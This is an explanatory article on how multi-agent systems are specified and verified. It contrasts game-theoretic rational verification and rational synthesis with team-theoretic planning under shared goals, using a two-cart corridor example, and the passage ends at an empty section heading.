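# Shared goals and self-interested goals in specifying multi-agent systems

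## Agents, goals and strategies: what a multi-agent specification says

In a multi-agent system, several agents (robots, programs, software assistants working for different people) each choose their own actions, and the outcome depends on all their choices together. Researchers have modelled auctions, road traffic and computer security in this way. Anyone who builds or checks such a system has to write down what it should do, and there are two broad approaches. Game theory treats the agents as players who each pursue their own goal, and looks for behaviour that could persist among them. Team theory treats them as parts of one design, with a single designer choosing every agent's behaviour for one purpose. People confuse the two approaches largely because both use nearly the same mathematical objects.

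### Two carts in a corridor

Two delivery carts, A and B, share a corridor one lane wide. At each step, each cart either goes or waits, without seeing the other's choice. A cart delivers when it goes and the other waits. If both go, they crash and neither delivers. If both wait, nothing happens. A crash has no effect beyond that step, and the carts face the same choice at every step, forever.

The usual formal model for a situation like this is a concurrent game structure. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, the actions open to each agent, a start state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and combination of actions. The carts need four states to record what just happened: A delivered, B delivered, the carts crashed, or nothing happened, which is also the start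 state. Each state has four combinations of actions, so the transition function has 16 entries. The number of entries grows quickly as agents are added, and ten carts with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions at every state.

A run is the infinite sequence of states that the system passes through. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history it may have observed. Cart A's strategy must cover even histories that would never arise while B keeps to its own strategy, because otherwise we could not work out what would happen if B behaved differently. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent.

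In the corridor example, the profile alone determines the run. Most real systems also have an environment, which is everything outside the agents' control that affects the run. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a traveller, an expense handler and a manager process a travel claim. The three agents decide how to route the claim and whether to approve it, but the environment determines the quality of the traveller's documentation. Because the run depends on both the profile and the environment's behaviour, a profile guarantees a property only if the property holds for every possible behaviour of the environment.

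A strategy can't be stored as a list of instructions, one for each history, because there are infinitely many histories. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore represent strategies as finite-state machines, which are small programs with a fixed number of internal states. These are sufficient for the goals considered here. For example, "always go" needs one internal state, while "go at odd steps, wait at even steps" needs two.

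We will use three strategy profiles for the carts. In the one-sided profile, A always goes and B always waits. In the both-go profile, both carts always go. In the alternating profile, A goes at odd steps and waits at even steps, while B does the reverse. Each cart's own goal is to deliver again and again. The system-wide requirement is that both carts deliver again and again and never crash.

| Profile | The run | A's goal | B's goal | System-wide requirement |
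|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | A delivers at every step | holds | fails | fails |
| Both-go | a crash at every step | fails | fails | fails |
| Alternating | A and B deliver in turn | holds | holds | holds |

### A language for "always" and "again and again"

Phrases like "again and again" need an exact meaning before anyone can check them. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of a run over time, supplies one. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step and combines them with "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬) and a few temporal operators:

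- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds eventually, now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds always, from now on.
- p U q: q holds eventually, and p holds at every step until then.

The operators nest, and G F p is the combination that the carts need. It means that at every point of the run, p is true then or still lies ahead, so that p holds infinitely often. Write a for "A delivers", b for "B delivers" and c for "crash". Cart A's goal is then G F a, cart B's goal is G F b, and the system-wide requirement is

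G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c.

In this formula, G ¬c is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A single crash, such as one at step 500, refutes it. G F a is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives the example of a printer on which every job that starts will eventually finish. No finite part of a run can refute G F a, however long cart A has stood still, because the next delivery may still come.

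LTL also has a version for runs that end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses it because its agents learn by trial and error in episodes of limited length. On a finite run, G F a is true exactly when A delivers at the last step, so a designer who wants A to deliver again and again has to write something else, such as a minimum number of deliveries per episode.

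### Checking, constructing, and what they cost

Verification means checking whether a given system meets a specification. Synthesis means constructing a system that meets it, or finding out that none exists. For the carts, verification might start from the alternating profile and confirm that its run satisfies the formula above. Synthesis would start from the formula and produce the alternating profile or another profile whose run satisfies it.

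Computer scientists sort such tasks by the time or memory that they take in the worst case as the input grows. Three classes come up repeatedly in work on multi-agent systems:

- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.
- NEXP: problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.
- 2EXPTIME: problems that a computer can solve in doubly exponential time, 2 to the power of 2^p(n) for some polynomial p of the input size n.

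A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Verifying a finite system against an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, and LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Even when p(n) = n, a double-exponential bound of 2^(2^p(n)) allows about four billion steps for an input of size 5 and about 18 billion billion for an input of size 6.

These are worst cases, though. Adalat and colleagues translate each agent's objective into an automaton. This can take doubly exponential time, but they point out that objectives in practice tend to be simple enough for existing tools to finish in milliseconds. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete both when a central controller picks all the strategies and when each agent picks its own under stated assumptions about the others, so the classification is no reason to prefer either approach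 to design. Their result assumes that every agent sees the whole history.

### Goal, requirement and solution concept

The word "specification" can mean an agent's goal, a requirement on the whole system, or a rule about which behaviour to consider. A goal is the property one agent is supposed to pursue, such as G F a for cart A. A system-wide requirement is a property that the system's run must have, no matter which agents bring it about.

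The requirement for the carts includes more than their two goals taken together. Suppose that A goes alone at the first step, B goes alone at the second, both go at the third, and the pattern repeats forever. Both carts deliver again and again, so both goals hold, but there is a crash at every third step. Neither goal contains the clause G ¬c, so whoever writes the specification has to add it separately.

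The travel-claim example has a similar gap. The traveller's goal is to get the claim approved. The expense handler's goal covers only the claims that reach the handler, who must approve the well-documented ones and deny or send back the rest. The manager decides on claims that the traveller marks as internal, and may approve or deny them freely. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a profile that guarantees all three goals, in which the traveller marks poorly documented claims as internal and the manager approves all internal claims. If the organisation also wanted every approved claim to be well documented, this profile would fail that requirement even though every agent met its own goal.

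A solution concept is the rule that says which strategy profiles count. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Write σᵢ for agent i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the others, and uᵢ for how well agent i does. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

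When goals either hold or fail, as with the carts, uᵢ is 1 if agent i's goal holds and 0 if it fails. An agent can then do better only by making a failed goal hold. The definition refers to each agent's own goal and to changes by one agent at a time, but not to the system-wide requirement.

Adalat and colleagues keep all of these elements separate, which makes their set-up a useful model. Each agent has a temporal objective, such as reaching a target without a collision, and a minimum probability of achieving it, such as 0.9. The agent's payoff is its probability of success. The solution concept is a separate constraint on the strategy profile. Their main problem is to find an equilibrium in which one chosen agent meets its threshold, even if the others miss theirs. They call an equilibrium "jointly satisfying" if every agent meets its threshold. They also stress that an equilibrium can exist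 even when none meets the threshold. Rational verification, the study of which temporal properties hold in some or all equilibria of a system, relies on the same separation.

### Two meanings of "cooperative"

In much of artificial intelligence and control theory, a "cooperative" system is one whose agents share a goal. The formal version is the common-payoff game, in which every player always receives the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes such games as models of joint action towards a common goal.

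In cooperative game theory, players keep separate goals, which may conflict, but they can make binding agreements with each other. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)* (2023) notes that the players can avoid this outcome if they can make a binding agreement. Their preferences can stay the same, but they need a mechanism to enforce the agreement. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that such a mechanism exists and leave its nature open.

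The two meanings of "cooperative" are independent. Carts from rival firms could be bound by an enforceable contract to alternate, which would make them cooperative in the game theorist's sense without a common goal. Two carts from the same warehouse could share the whole system-wide requirement as their goal but have no way to make an agreement.

### Who chooses the strategies?

Suppose now that one engineer writes the software for both carts, cares only about the system-wide requirement, and installs the alternating profile. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if neither cart could gain by switching strategies on its own. But neither cart can switch, because the engineer chooses both strategies, so it is unclear why the engineer should check whether either cart would gain by switching.

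Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, wrote that "there is rarely a role for equilibrium analysis" when a designer spreads the control of one system over several agents with a common payoff, because the agents are not free to deviate from their algorithm. They would judge such a system by the value its joint behaviour achieves and by the computation, communication and learning time it takes. De Giacomo and colleagues take the same view of a process under central control, where "agent autonomy plays no role".

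That answer seems right if somebody really does fix every strategy, but a shared goal alone does not ensure this. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating every common-payoff game as a single decision problem over joint actions. The simplification is correct for a central planner but fails for agents that learn independently, because it preserves the best achievable value while losing the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick.

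The carts have this difficulty. Suppose both have the full system-wide requirement as their goal, and each plans by itself. Two alternating schedules are equally good, one in which A takes the odd steps and one in which B does. If A chooses the first and B the second, each follows a schedule that would work if the other followed it too, but together they crash at every odd step and stand still at every even one.

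## Agents with goals of their own: checking what holds in equilibrium

Suppose the two carts belong to rival firms. Each firm programs its own cart to deliver again and again, and neither firm minds a crash unless it causes missed deliveries. No engineer can install the alternating profile in both carts, but the building's owner still needs to know whether the run will satisfy the system-wide requirement. Rational verification addresses such questions by taking the agents' goals as given and checking which temporal properties hold in the system's Nash equilibria.

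### The case for checking only equilibria

Ordinary verification covers every run a system could produce. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that this can be too strict for a system whose agents act for different people. Each agent chooses its strategy to pursue the goal its owner gave it, so some runs can arise only if an agent gives up its own goal for nothing. If a property fails only on those runs, the failure has no practical relevance. On this view, "correct behaviour would correspond to rational behaviour".

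Goals also explain behaviour that a list of permitted actions does not. For example, eBay auctions end at a fixed deadline, and many bidders wait until the last moment to bid. A model of the auction rules allows late bids, but it also allows many other bidding patterns. To explain why late bids are common, we also need to know what the bidders want.

Brice (2024–2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, makes a similar case by comparing a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift must reach every requested floor, even if a child keeps pressing the button for floor 1, so it makes sense to verify it against anything its users might do. The car must, above all, not kill anyone. If its designers had to allow for all other drivers conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy would be to leave the car locked in a garage. They can design a useful car only if they assume that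 other drivers have ordinary goals of their own.

The assumption that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium is easier to dispute. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that game theory has many notions of rationality and defend Nash equilibrium only as "a natural and appropriate starting point". Other solution concepts, such as the core, which allows for groups of agents changing strategy together, can select different runs. The analyst also has to know the agents' goals, because a run that looks irrational under the wrong goal may be what an agent's owner wants.

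### Some equilibria or all of them

The formal model is the concurrent game structure from the previous section, with an LTL goal γᵢ for each agent i. As before, an agent cares only whether its goal holds. Write NE(G) for the set of Nash equilibria of the game G, and π(σ) for the run that a profile σ produces. Given an LTL property φ, rational verification asks two main questions:

- E-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for some σ in NE(G)?
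- A-Nash: does π(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(G)?

In the corridor, the goals are still G F a and G F b, and φ is the system-wide requirement. The alternating profile is an equilibrium because both goals already hold. The one-sided profile is also an equilibrium. Cart B never delivers, but cart A goes at every step, so if B went, it would only cause crashes. The both-go profile, in which the carts crash forever, is an equilibrium too, because a cart that stopped going would let the other deliver but still deliver nothing itself.

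The answer to E-Nash is yes, because of the alternating profile, and the answer to A-Nash is no, because of the other two. This tells the building's owner that good behaviour could persist once the carts had settled into it, but that the firms' self-interest does not guarantee it. The profile in which both carts always wait, whatever happens, is not an equilibrium, because either cart could deliver at every step by going instead.

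### Finding equilibria through punishment

There are infinitely many strategies, so no algorithm can test every profile. Gutierrez and colleagues look for suitable runs instead. An agent whose goal holds on a run has no reason to deviate from it, so only the agents whose goals fail need to be checked. If such an agent j deviates at some step and the other agents can then act together to keep j's goal from ever holding, j gains nothing. A joint strategy of the others that does this is called a punishment strategy against j, and j's punishment region is the set of states from which they have one.

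The central theorem concerns ultimately periodic runs, which repeat a loop forever after a finite opening. Such a run comes from a Nash equilibrium if and only if every one-step deviation by every loser leads into that loser's punishment region. If some deviation led outside the region, the loser could make that move and then achieve its goal, so the profile would not be an equilibrium. If no deviation does, we can build an equilibrium in which every agent follows the run and, if a loser deviates, the others switch to punishing it forever.

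In the corridor, cart B can punish cart A from any state by going at every step, and A can do the same to B. Every state therefore lies in both punishment regions, so by the theorem every ultimately periodic run of the corridor comes from some equilibrium. This includes the run on which both carts stand still forever. In one equilibrium that produces this run, each cart waits until the other has gone, and then goes at every step. A cart that breaks the standstill makes one delivery and then never makes another, so it still fails its goal, which requires infinitely many.

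If an LTL property fails on some run of a finite system, it also fails on an ultimately periodic run. A-Nash therefore has the same answer as ordinary verification for every LTL property of the corridor. Assuming equilibrium rules out some strategy profiles but none of the ultimately periodic runs. How much the assumption narrows the analysis of other systems depends on how easily their agents can block one another.

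The algorithm turns the theorem into a search:

1. Translate each goal into an automaton that reads the run, and let all the automata run alongside the game. Each state then carries a whole number for each agent, called a priority. The agent's goal holds if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For cart A, the state "A delivered" gets priority 0 and the other three states get 1.
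2. Compute the punishment region of each agent j. This means solving a game between two players, one of whom controls all the other agents and moves first at each step, while j replies. Games with this kind of winning condition are called parity games.
3. Pick a set of agents W as the winners. Delete every state and every move that would let a loser escape punishment.
4. Search what remains for a run on which every agent in W achieves its goal. For E-Nash, require that the run satisfy φ as well.
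5. If there is no such run, try another set W.

For A-Nash, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium that violates φ. If it finds one, that equilibrium is a counterexample, and the search also yields a strategy for each agent.

### The EVE tool and its experiments

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented the algorithm in EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes each agent as a small module with rules for its possible actions, gives it an LTL goal, and adds the property to check. One test case was a gossip protocol, in which servers called replica managers hold copies of the same data. Each manager either serves clients or gossips, which means exchanging updates with other managers, and its goal is to gossip again and again. The table gives EVE's running times in seconds on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The researchers stopped any computation after 7,200 seconds.

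| Replica managers | States | Transitions | Does an equilibrium exist? | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 3.51 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 633.68 | 336.42 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203.05 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

EVE was much faster than its two closest competitors. With four managers, PRALINE took 548 seconds to answer the E-Nash question and MCMAS took 3,258 seconds. Part of the gap arises because neither tool can take a property φ directly, so the researchers had to add two artificial agents who each set a switch. One agent's goal is for φ to hold or the switches to match, and the other's is for φ to hold or the switches to differ. Whenever φ fails, one of the two loses and could win by flipping its switch. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium only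 if the original game has one that satisfies φ.

These experiments measure speed and are weak evidence that rational verification finds things that ordinary verification misses. The A-Nash property for the gossip protocol was that at least one manager serves clients infinitely often. But the protocol's rules send a manager back to serving whenever another manager is gossiping at the same time, so the managers can't all gossip forever, and the property holds on every run, including those that aren't equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues say they chose the cases only to evaluate performance.

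Another of their examples is closer to the carts. Two robots start at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each wants to reach the corner where the other started. Both must move one square at every step, and the safety requirement is that they never occupy the same square. On one 4 × 4 map, only one robot has a place where it can shuttle between two squares while the other passes, and no equilibrium brings both robots to their corners safely. On another map, both robots have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists. The researchers also timed EVE on random maps, five per grid size. Deciding whether a safe equilibrium existed took an average of 1.2 seconds on 3 × 3 grids and 49 seconds on 7 × 7 grids.

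The answer also depends on what the agents can observe. In EVE, strategies can depend on the other agents' past actions, while in PRALINE and MCMAS they can depend only on past states. Gutierrez and colleagues tested the tools on a three-player game in which EVE found an equilibrium and the other two found none. They also describe a second model that behaves the same way step for step but does have an equilibrium in state-based strategies, so the result for such strategies can depend on how the model is written. Seeing actions helps because agents have to know who deviated before they can punish anyone. This makes no difference in the corridor, where each of the four states reveals what both carts just did.

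### Why the problem is hard, and what makes it easier

For LTL goals, E-Nash and A-Nash are both 2EXPTIME-complete. Checking whether a given profile of finite-state strategies is an equilibrium is only PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary LTL verification. E-Nash is this hard because it contains LTL synthesis as a special case. If two agents have opposite goals, φ and ¬φ, an equilibrium that satisfies φ exists exactly when the first agent has a strategy that forces φ. In such an equilibrium, the second agent cannot make φ fail by changing its strategy, so the first agent's strategy forces φ. Conversely, if the first agent has a strategy that forces φ, any profile that includes it is an equilibrium that satisfies φ.

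The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goals, exponential in the number of agents, and polynomial in the number of states, so long goals are the main obstacle. In the EVE experiments, too, most of the time went into translating the goals and the system description into a parity game.

Researchers have therefore studied simpler goals. One useful class is GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1"), whose formulas have the form "if these things happen again and again, then those things happen again and again". The carts' goals G F a and G F b fit this pattern with nothing on the "if" side. In a mean-payoff game, each agent instead receives a number at every step and wants the highest possible long-run average.

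| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A problem is "fixed-parameter tractable" if it can be solved in polynomial time apart from a factor that depends only on a chosen parameter. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

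If there are more than two agents and they cannot see everything that happens, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equilibrium exists. If the model includes chance and each agent wants its LTL goal to hold with probability one, the main questions remain 2EXPTIME-complete. But if agents may randomise and want to maximise their expected payoff, it is undecidable whether some equilibrium gives every agent a payoff within a specified range, even when payoffs arrive only at the end of the game. Brice shows that this problem becomes NP-complete if every agent is extremely averse to risk and considers only the worst outcome that could occur.

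### Designing a system for rational users

The analysis so far has taken the system as fixed. A designer who controls one of the agents can also choose that agent's strategy with the other agents' goals in mind. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) introduced this problem in *Rational Synthesis*. Traditional synthesis treats a system's environment as hostile, as if all its users were conspiring to make the system fail. Fisman and colleagues asked whether a designer can take advantage of the users' own goals.

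One example is a file-sharing network with two agents that each want to download again and again but gain nothing from uploading. A download succeeds only if the other agent uploads at the same time. Agent 0 can't force Agent 1 to upload, so traditional synthesis finds no solution. But Agent 0 can announce that it will upload at the first step and then copy what Agent 1 did in the previous step. Agent 1 must then upload again and again to keep downloading, and will do so if it is rational.

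In the general problem, the designer has a goal φ₀ for the system, and the users have goals φ₁ to φₙ. A solution is a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each user. The resulting run must satisfy φ₀, and the users' strategies must form an equilibrium given the system's strategy. The system's strategy need not be a best reply to theirs, because the designer controls the system.

This version is now called cooperative rational synthesis because it relies on users to follow the suggestion. Fisman and colleagues give technical standards as a case where this is plausible. When a body such as the IEEE publishes one, programmers tend to assume that other programs will follow it. If the standard is an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to write a program that departs from it.

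Without such a shared expectation, the users might settle on an equilibrium that violates φ₀. Kupferman later developed a non-cooperative version of the problem with Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi. *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) defines this version as requiring the designer to find a strategy for the system such that φ₀ holds in every equilibrium among the users. The cooperative and non-cooperative versions correspond roughly to E-Nash and A-Nash, respectively.

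In the corridor example, suppose the building's owner controls cart A and wants the full system-wide requirement, while a rival firm controls cart B and wants only G F b. In the cooperative version, the owner can have A go at odd steps and wait at even ones, and suggest the reverse to B. This strategy fails in the non-cooperative version because B could go at every step, crashing at the odd steps and delivering at the even ones. That reply is rational because it satisfies G F b, but it violates the system-wide requirement.

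The strategy works if cart A alternates as before but goes at every step after the first crash. If B ever goes at an odd step, the carts crash and B makes no deliveries from then on. B could have achieved its goal by waiting at odd steps, so a reply that causes a crash is never rational. In every rational reply, B waits at all the odd steps and delivers at infinitely many of the even ones, so the whole requirement holds. The owner now has a guarantee that was missing when both firms chose freely, because cart A commits to its strategy before B replies.

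Cooperative and non-cooperative rational synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, but their complexity differs for simpler goals. Condurache and colleagues report that cooperative synthesis takes polynomial time if every agent wants to visit some set of states infinitely often. They place the non-cooperative problem in PSPACE and show that it also takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed.

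The repaired strategy relies on cart A's threat to give up its own deliveries after a crash in order to stop B's. This threat is believable because the owner has programmed it in. When agents remain free to choose, however, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that no agent would rationally carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. This requirement doesn't rule out the crashes in the original corridor, where the owner controls neither cart. If one cart always goes, the other can do no better than to keep going too, whatever has happened before, so the both-go profile is subgame perfect.

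Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*, solved the non-cooperative problem for this stricter notion of rationality. They recast it as a debate among three players. The first proposes a strategy for the system. The second presents a reply by the users that makes the system fail. The third tries to show that this reply isn't subgame perfect, or that the system succeeds after all. The first player must not see the exchange between the other two, because it could then adjust the system's strategy in response. For parity goals, the resulting algorithm takes doubly exponential time, or single exponential time if the number of users is fixed.

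### When no rational behaviour exists

If a game has no equilibria, every property trivially holds in all of them. Consider two agents who each set a switch once, where one wants the switches to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by choosing differently, so no profile of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium. EVE's procedure for A-Nash would then return "yes" for any property φ and also for ¬φ, so it makes sense to check first that an equilibrium exists.

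The same thing can happen when a designer's strategy is tested against all rational replies. A strategy counts as good if it leaves the other agents with no rational reply, which *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) calls the "temptation of chaos". The problem arises in mean-payoff games in which agents take turns, because some of these games have no subgame-perfect equilibria, although they all have Nash equilibria.

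Brice gives an example in which the system has no choices to make and always receives a payoff of 0, so its only possible strategy does not guarantee a payoff above 1. The strategy still passes the formal test, because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibria and therefore none in which the payoff falls short.

Brice repairs the test by checking the strategy against replies that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever has happened before. Every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, and the repaired test, which Brice calls "achaotic", considers all the equilibria for that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. The system receives 0 in all of these equilibria, so the test now accepts a guarantee that the system receives more than some threshold only if the threshold is negative.

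The repair makes the test slightly harder to compute. For mean-payoff games, the original test is coNP-complete, while the achaotic version is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can get instant answers to questions in NP. In turn-based games with parity goals, subgame-perfect equilibria always exist, and the two tests agree.

### Learning equilibrium strategies

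All these methods need a complete model of the system. Adalat and colleagues instead use learning agents in games whose transition probabilities are unknown. Each agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if its goal holds and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its probability of success. Limiting the length of episodes guarantees that an equilibrium exists if agents may randomise.

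After training, the researchers make two separate checks. To test for equilibrium, they freeze all the agents except one, train that agent further, and see whether it improves. To test an agent's success probability, they run n new episodes and record the share in which its goal holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true probability. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. The first check can't replace the second, since an equilibrium need not meet the thresholds.

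They also prove a convergence result for an algorithm called Nash-Q, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every combination of actions in every state, treats each state as a small game, and computes an equilibrium of that game. The learned profile approaches an equilibrium if every relevant combination is tried often enough and tiny errors in the estimates can't make the algorithm switch to an equilibrium with quite different payoffs. In the experiments, the algorithm picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, so it may pass over one that would have met more of the agents' thresholds.

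The experiments covered eight games, including pursuit, harvesting from a common resource, and claiming territory. Nash-Q finished on only one of them, a repeated two-choice game, and ran past the 96-hour limit on the rest. For those, the researchers used faster algorithms that have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. In each game they reported the agent with the highest success rate, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. In seven games, the lower end of that agent's 95% confidence interval was above its threshold, and the extra training found combined gains of at most 0.044, within the tolerance of 0.05. A small combined gain does not prove that a profile is an equilibrium, since longer training might find a better deviation.

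The exception was the harvesting game, where the agent needed at least a 0.8 probability of collecting an apple without ever being zapped by another player. Its estimated probability was 0.817, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.860, so it was unclear whether the agent met the threshold. Extra training produced gains of 0.206, about four times the tolerance, which suggests the learned profile was not close to an equilibrium.

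## Agents with one shared goal: choosing the best joint plan

The engineer who writes the programs for both carts has a correct design if the two programs, running together, satisfy the system-wide requirement. It doesn't matter what either cart might gain by deviating, because neither can deviate.

The engineer also doesn't need equilibria to predict what the carts will do, because the engineer wrote both strategies. A test for equilibrium could reject a good design. Suppose only cart B's parcels matter, and staff need the corridor empty at every even step to cross. The engineer has B go at odd steps and A wait forever. If we gave A the goal of delivering again and again, this pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium, because A could deliver at the even steps, even though nobody wants it in the corridor then.

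The engineer also avoids the problem of games without equilibria. If finitely many profiles are available, at least one is team-optimal, meaning that no other scores higher on the shared objective.

Finding that profile can still be very hard, because writing both programs doesn't let each cart see what the other sees. If both carts saw everything, the engineer could write one central program and load a copy into each cart, which would carry out its own part of each joint action. The copies would stay coordinated because they would receive the same inputs, so the team would act as a single player. Three research traditions study teams whose members don't all see everything. Team decision theory comes from economics and control engineering, decentralised Markov decision processes from artificial intelligence, and distributed synthesis from formal verification.

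### Team decision theory

Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace the subject to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who studied one-off decisions in organisations, and to Hans Witsenhausen, who studied systems that change over time. In the general model, each controller i has some information at time t, which includes at least its own past observations and actions and at most everybody's. A control law tells it which action to take on that information. The designer chooses all the control laws together to maximise

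E[R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the whole team's reward at time t and β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The information structure records who knows what and when. Controllers might share everything at once, share it after a delay of k steps, pool it every k steps, or never share it.

In Mahajan and Mannan's example, two devices transmit over one channel. Each sees only its own queue, and a transmission fails if both send at once. The corridor example can be written as a one-step version of this problem. Each cart has a parcel with probability p, independently of the other, and sees only its own tray. An empty cart waits. The team earns 1 if a parcel gets through.

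| Plan | Chance of a delivery | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A goes when loaded | p | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each cart goes when loaded | 2p(1 − p) | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Both carts see both trays | 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.51 | 0.84 |

When p is above one half and the carts see only their own trays, the best plan keeps B waiting even when it is loaded. At p = 0.6, B waits with a load while the corridor is empty 24% of the time, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.84. The carts have no conflict of interest, so changing their incentives could not close the gap.

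Repeated decisions are harder still. A single controller can summarise everything it has seen as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the system. It can then find the best action for each belief by dynamic programming, which builds a long plan out of one-step choices. This method doesn't work directly for a team, because what cart A should conclude from B's behaviour depends on B's control law. If B goes whenever it is loaded, A can infer from B standing still that B's tray is empty, but if B always waits at the first step, A learns nothing from that wait. The engineer therefore has to choose whole control laws for the carts together, rather than settle their actions one at a time.

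There are two common ways around this difficulty. One is to improve a single controller's strategy while holding the others fixed, then move on to the next controller. This search can stop at a profile that is only person-by-person optimal, meaning no controller can improve it alone. The other is to imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share and gives each one a rule for using its private information. In the one-step example, the coordinator tells each cart either to go if loaded or to wait. This is a single-agent problem with four options, but the number of possible rules grows very quickly as the carts gather more private information.

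### Decentralised Markov decision processes

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) measure how much harder decentralisation makes planning. They define a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which has a finite set of states and in which each agent has its own actions and observations. The agents' joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and of each agent's observations, as well as a single reward for the team. Each agent's strategy depends only on its own observations. The planning problem is to decide whether some strategy profile earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps.

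If a single agent sees the whole state, the problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If a single agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With two or more agents that each see something different, it is NEXP-complete, provided that T is smaller than the number of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in NEXP, so none can solve every Dec-POMDP. Any exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

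With two possible observations per step and three steps, an agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation histories. If it has two actions, it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 deterministic strategies, and two such agents have about 268 million strategy profiles. With five steps, each agent has more than four billion billion strategies.

A problem with many candidate plans can still be easy if there is a shortcut to the best one. Bernstein and colleagues ruled out such a shortcut using a puzzle about tiling a square floor. The puzzle is to decide whether the floor can be tiled, given which types of tile may lie next to each other and which type belongs in the top left corner. This is NEXP-complete if the input gives the floor's width in binary, because a few digits can describe an enormous floor.

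In the team version of the puzzle, the environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a type of tile. If the positions are the same, the answers must match. If they are next to each other, the two tiles must be allowed as neighbours. The team receives −1 if its answers break one of these rules and 0 otherwise. Neither agent knows which position the other was shown, so the team can be sure of receiving 0 only if both agents answer from the same legal floor. For a floor 1,024 tiles wide, the environment can reveal both positions bit by bit in 40 steps, but the agents' strategies must describe more than a million tiles.

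If both agents saw both positions, they could choose two tiles that fit together for each pair, even if there were no legal way to tile the whole floor. The problem is hard because each agent has to answer without knowing what the other was asked.

### Distributed synthesis and information forks

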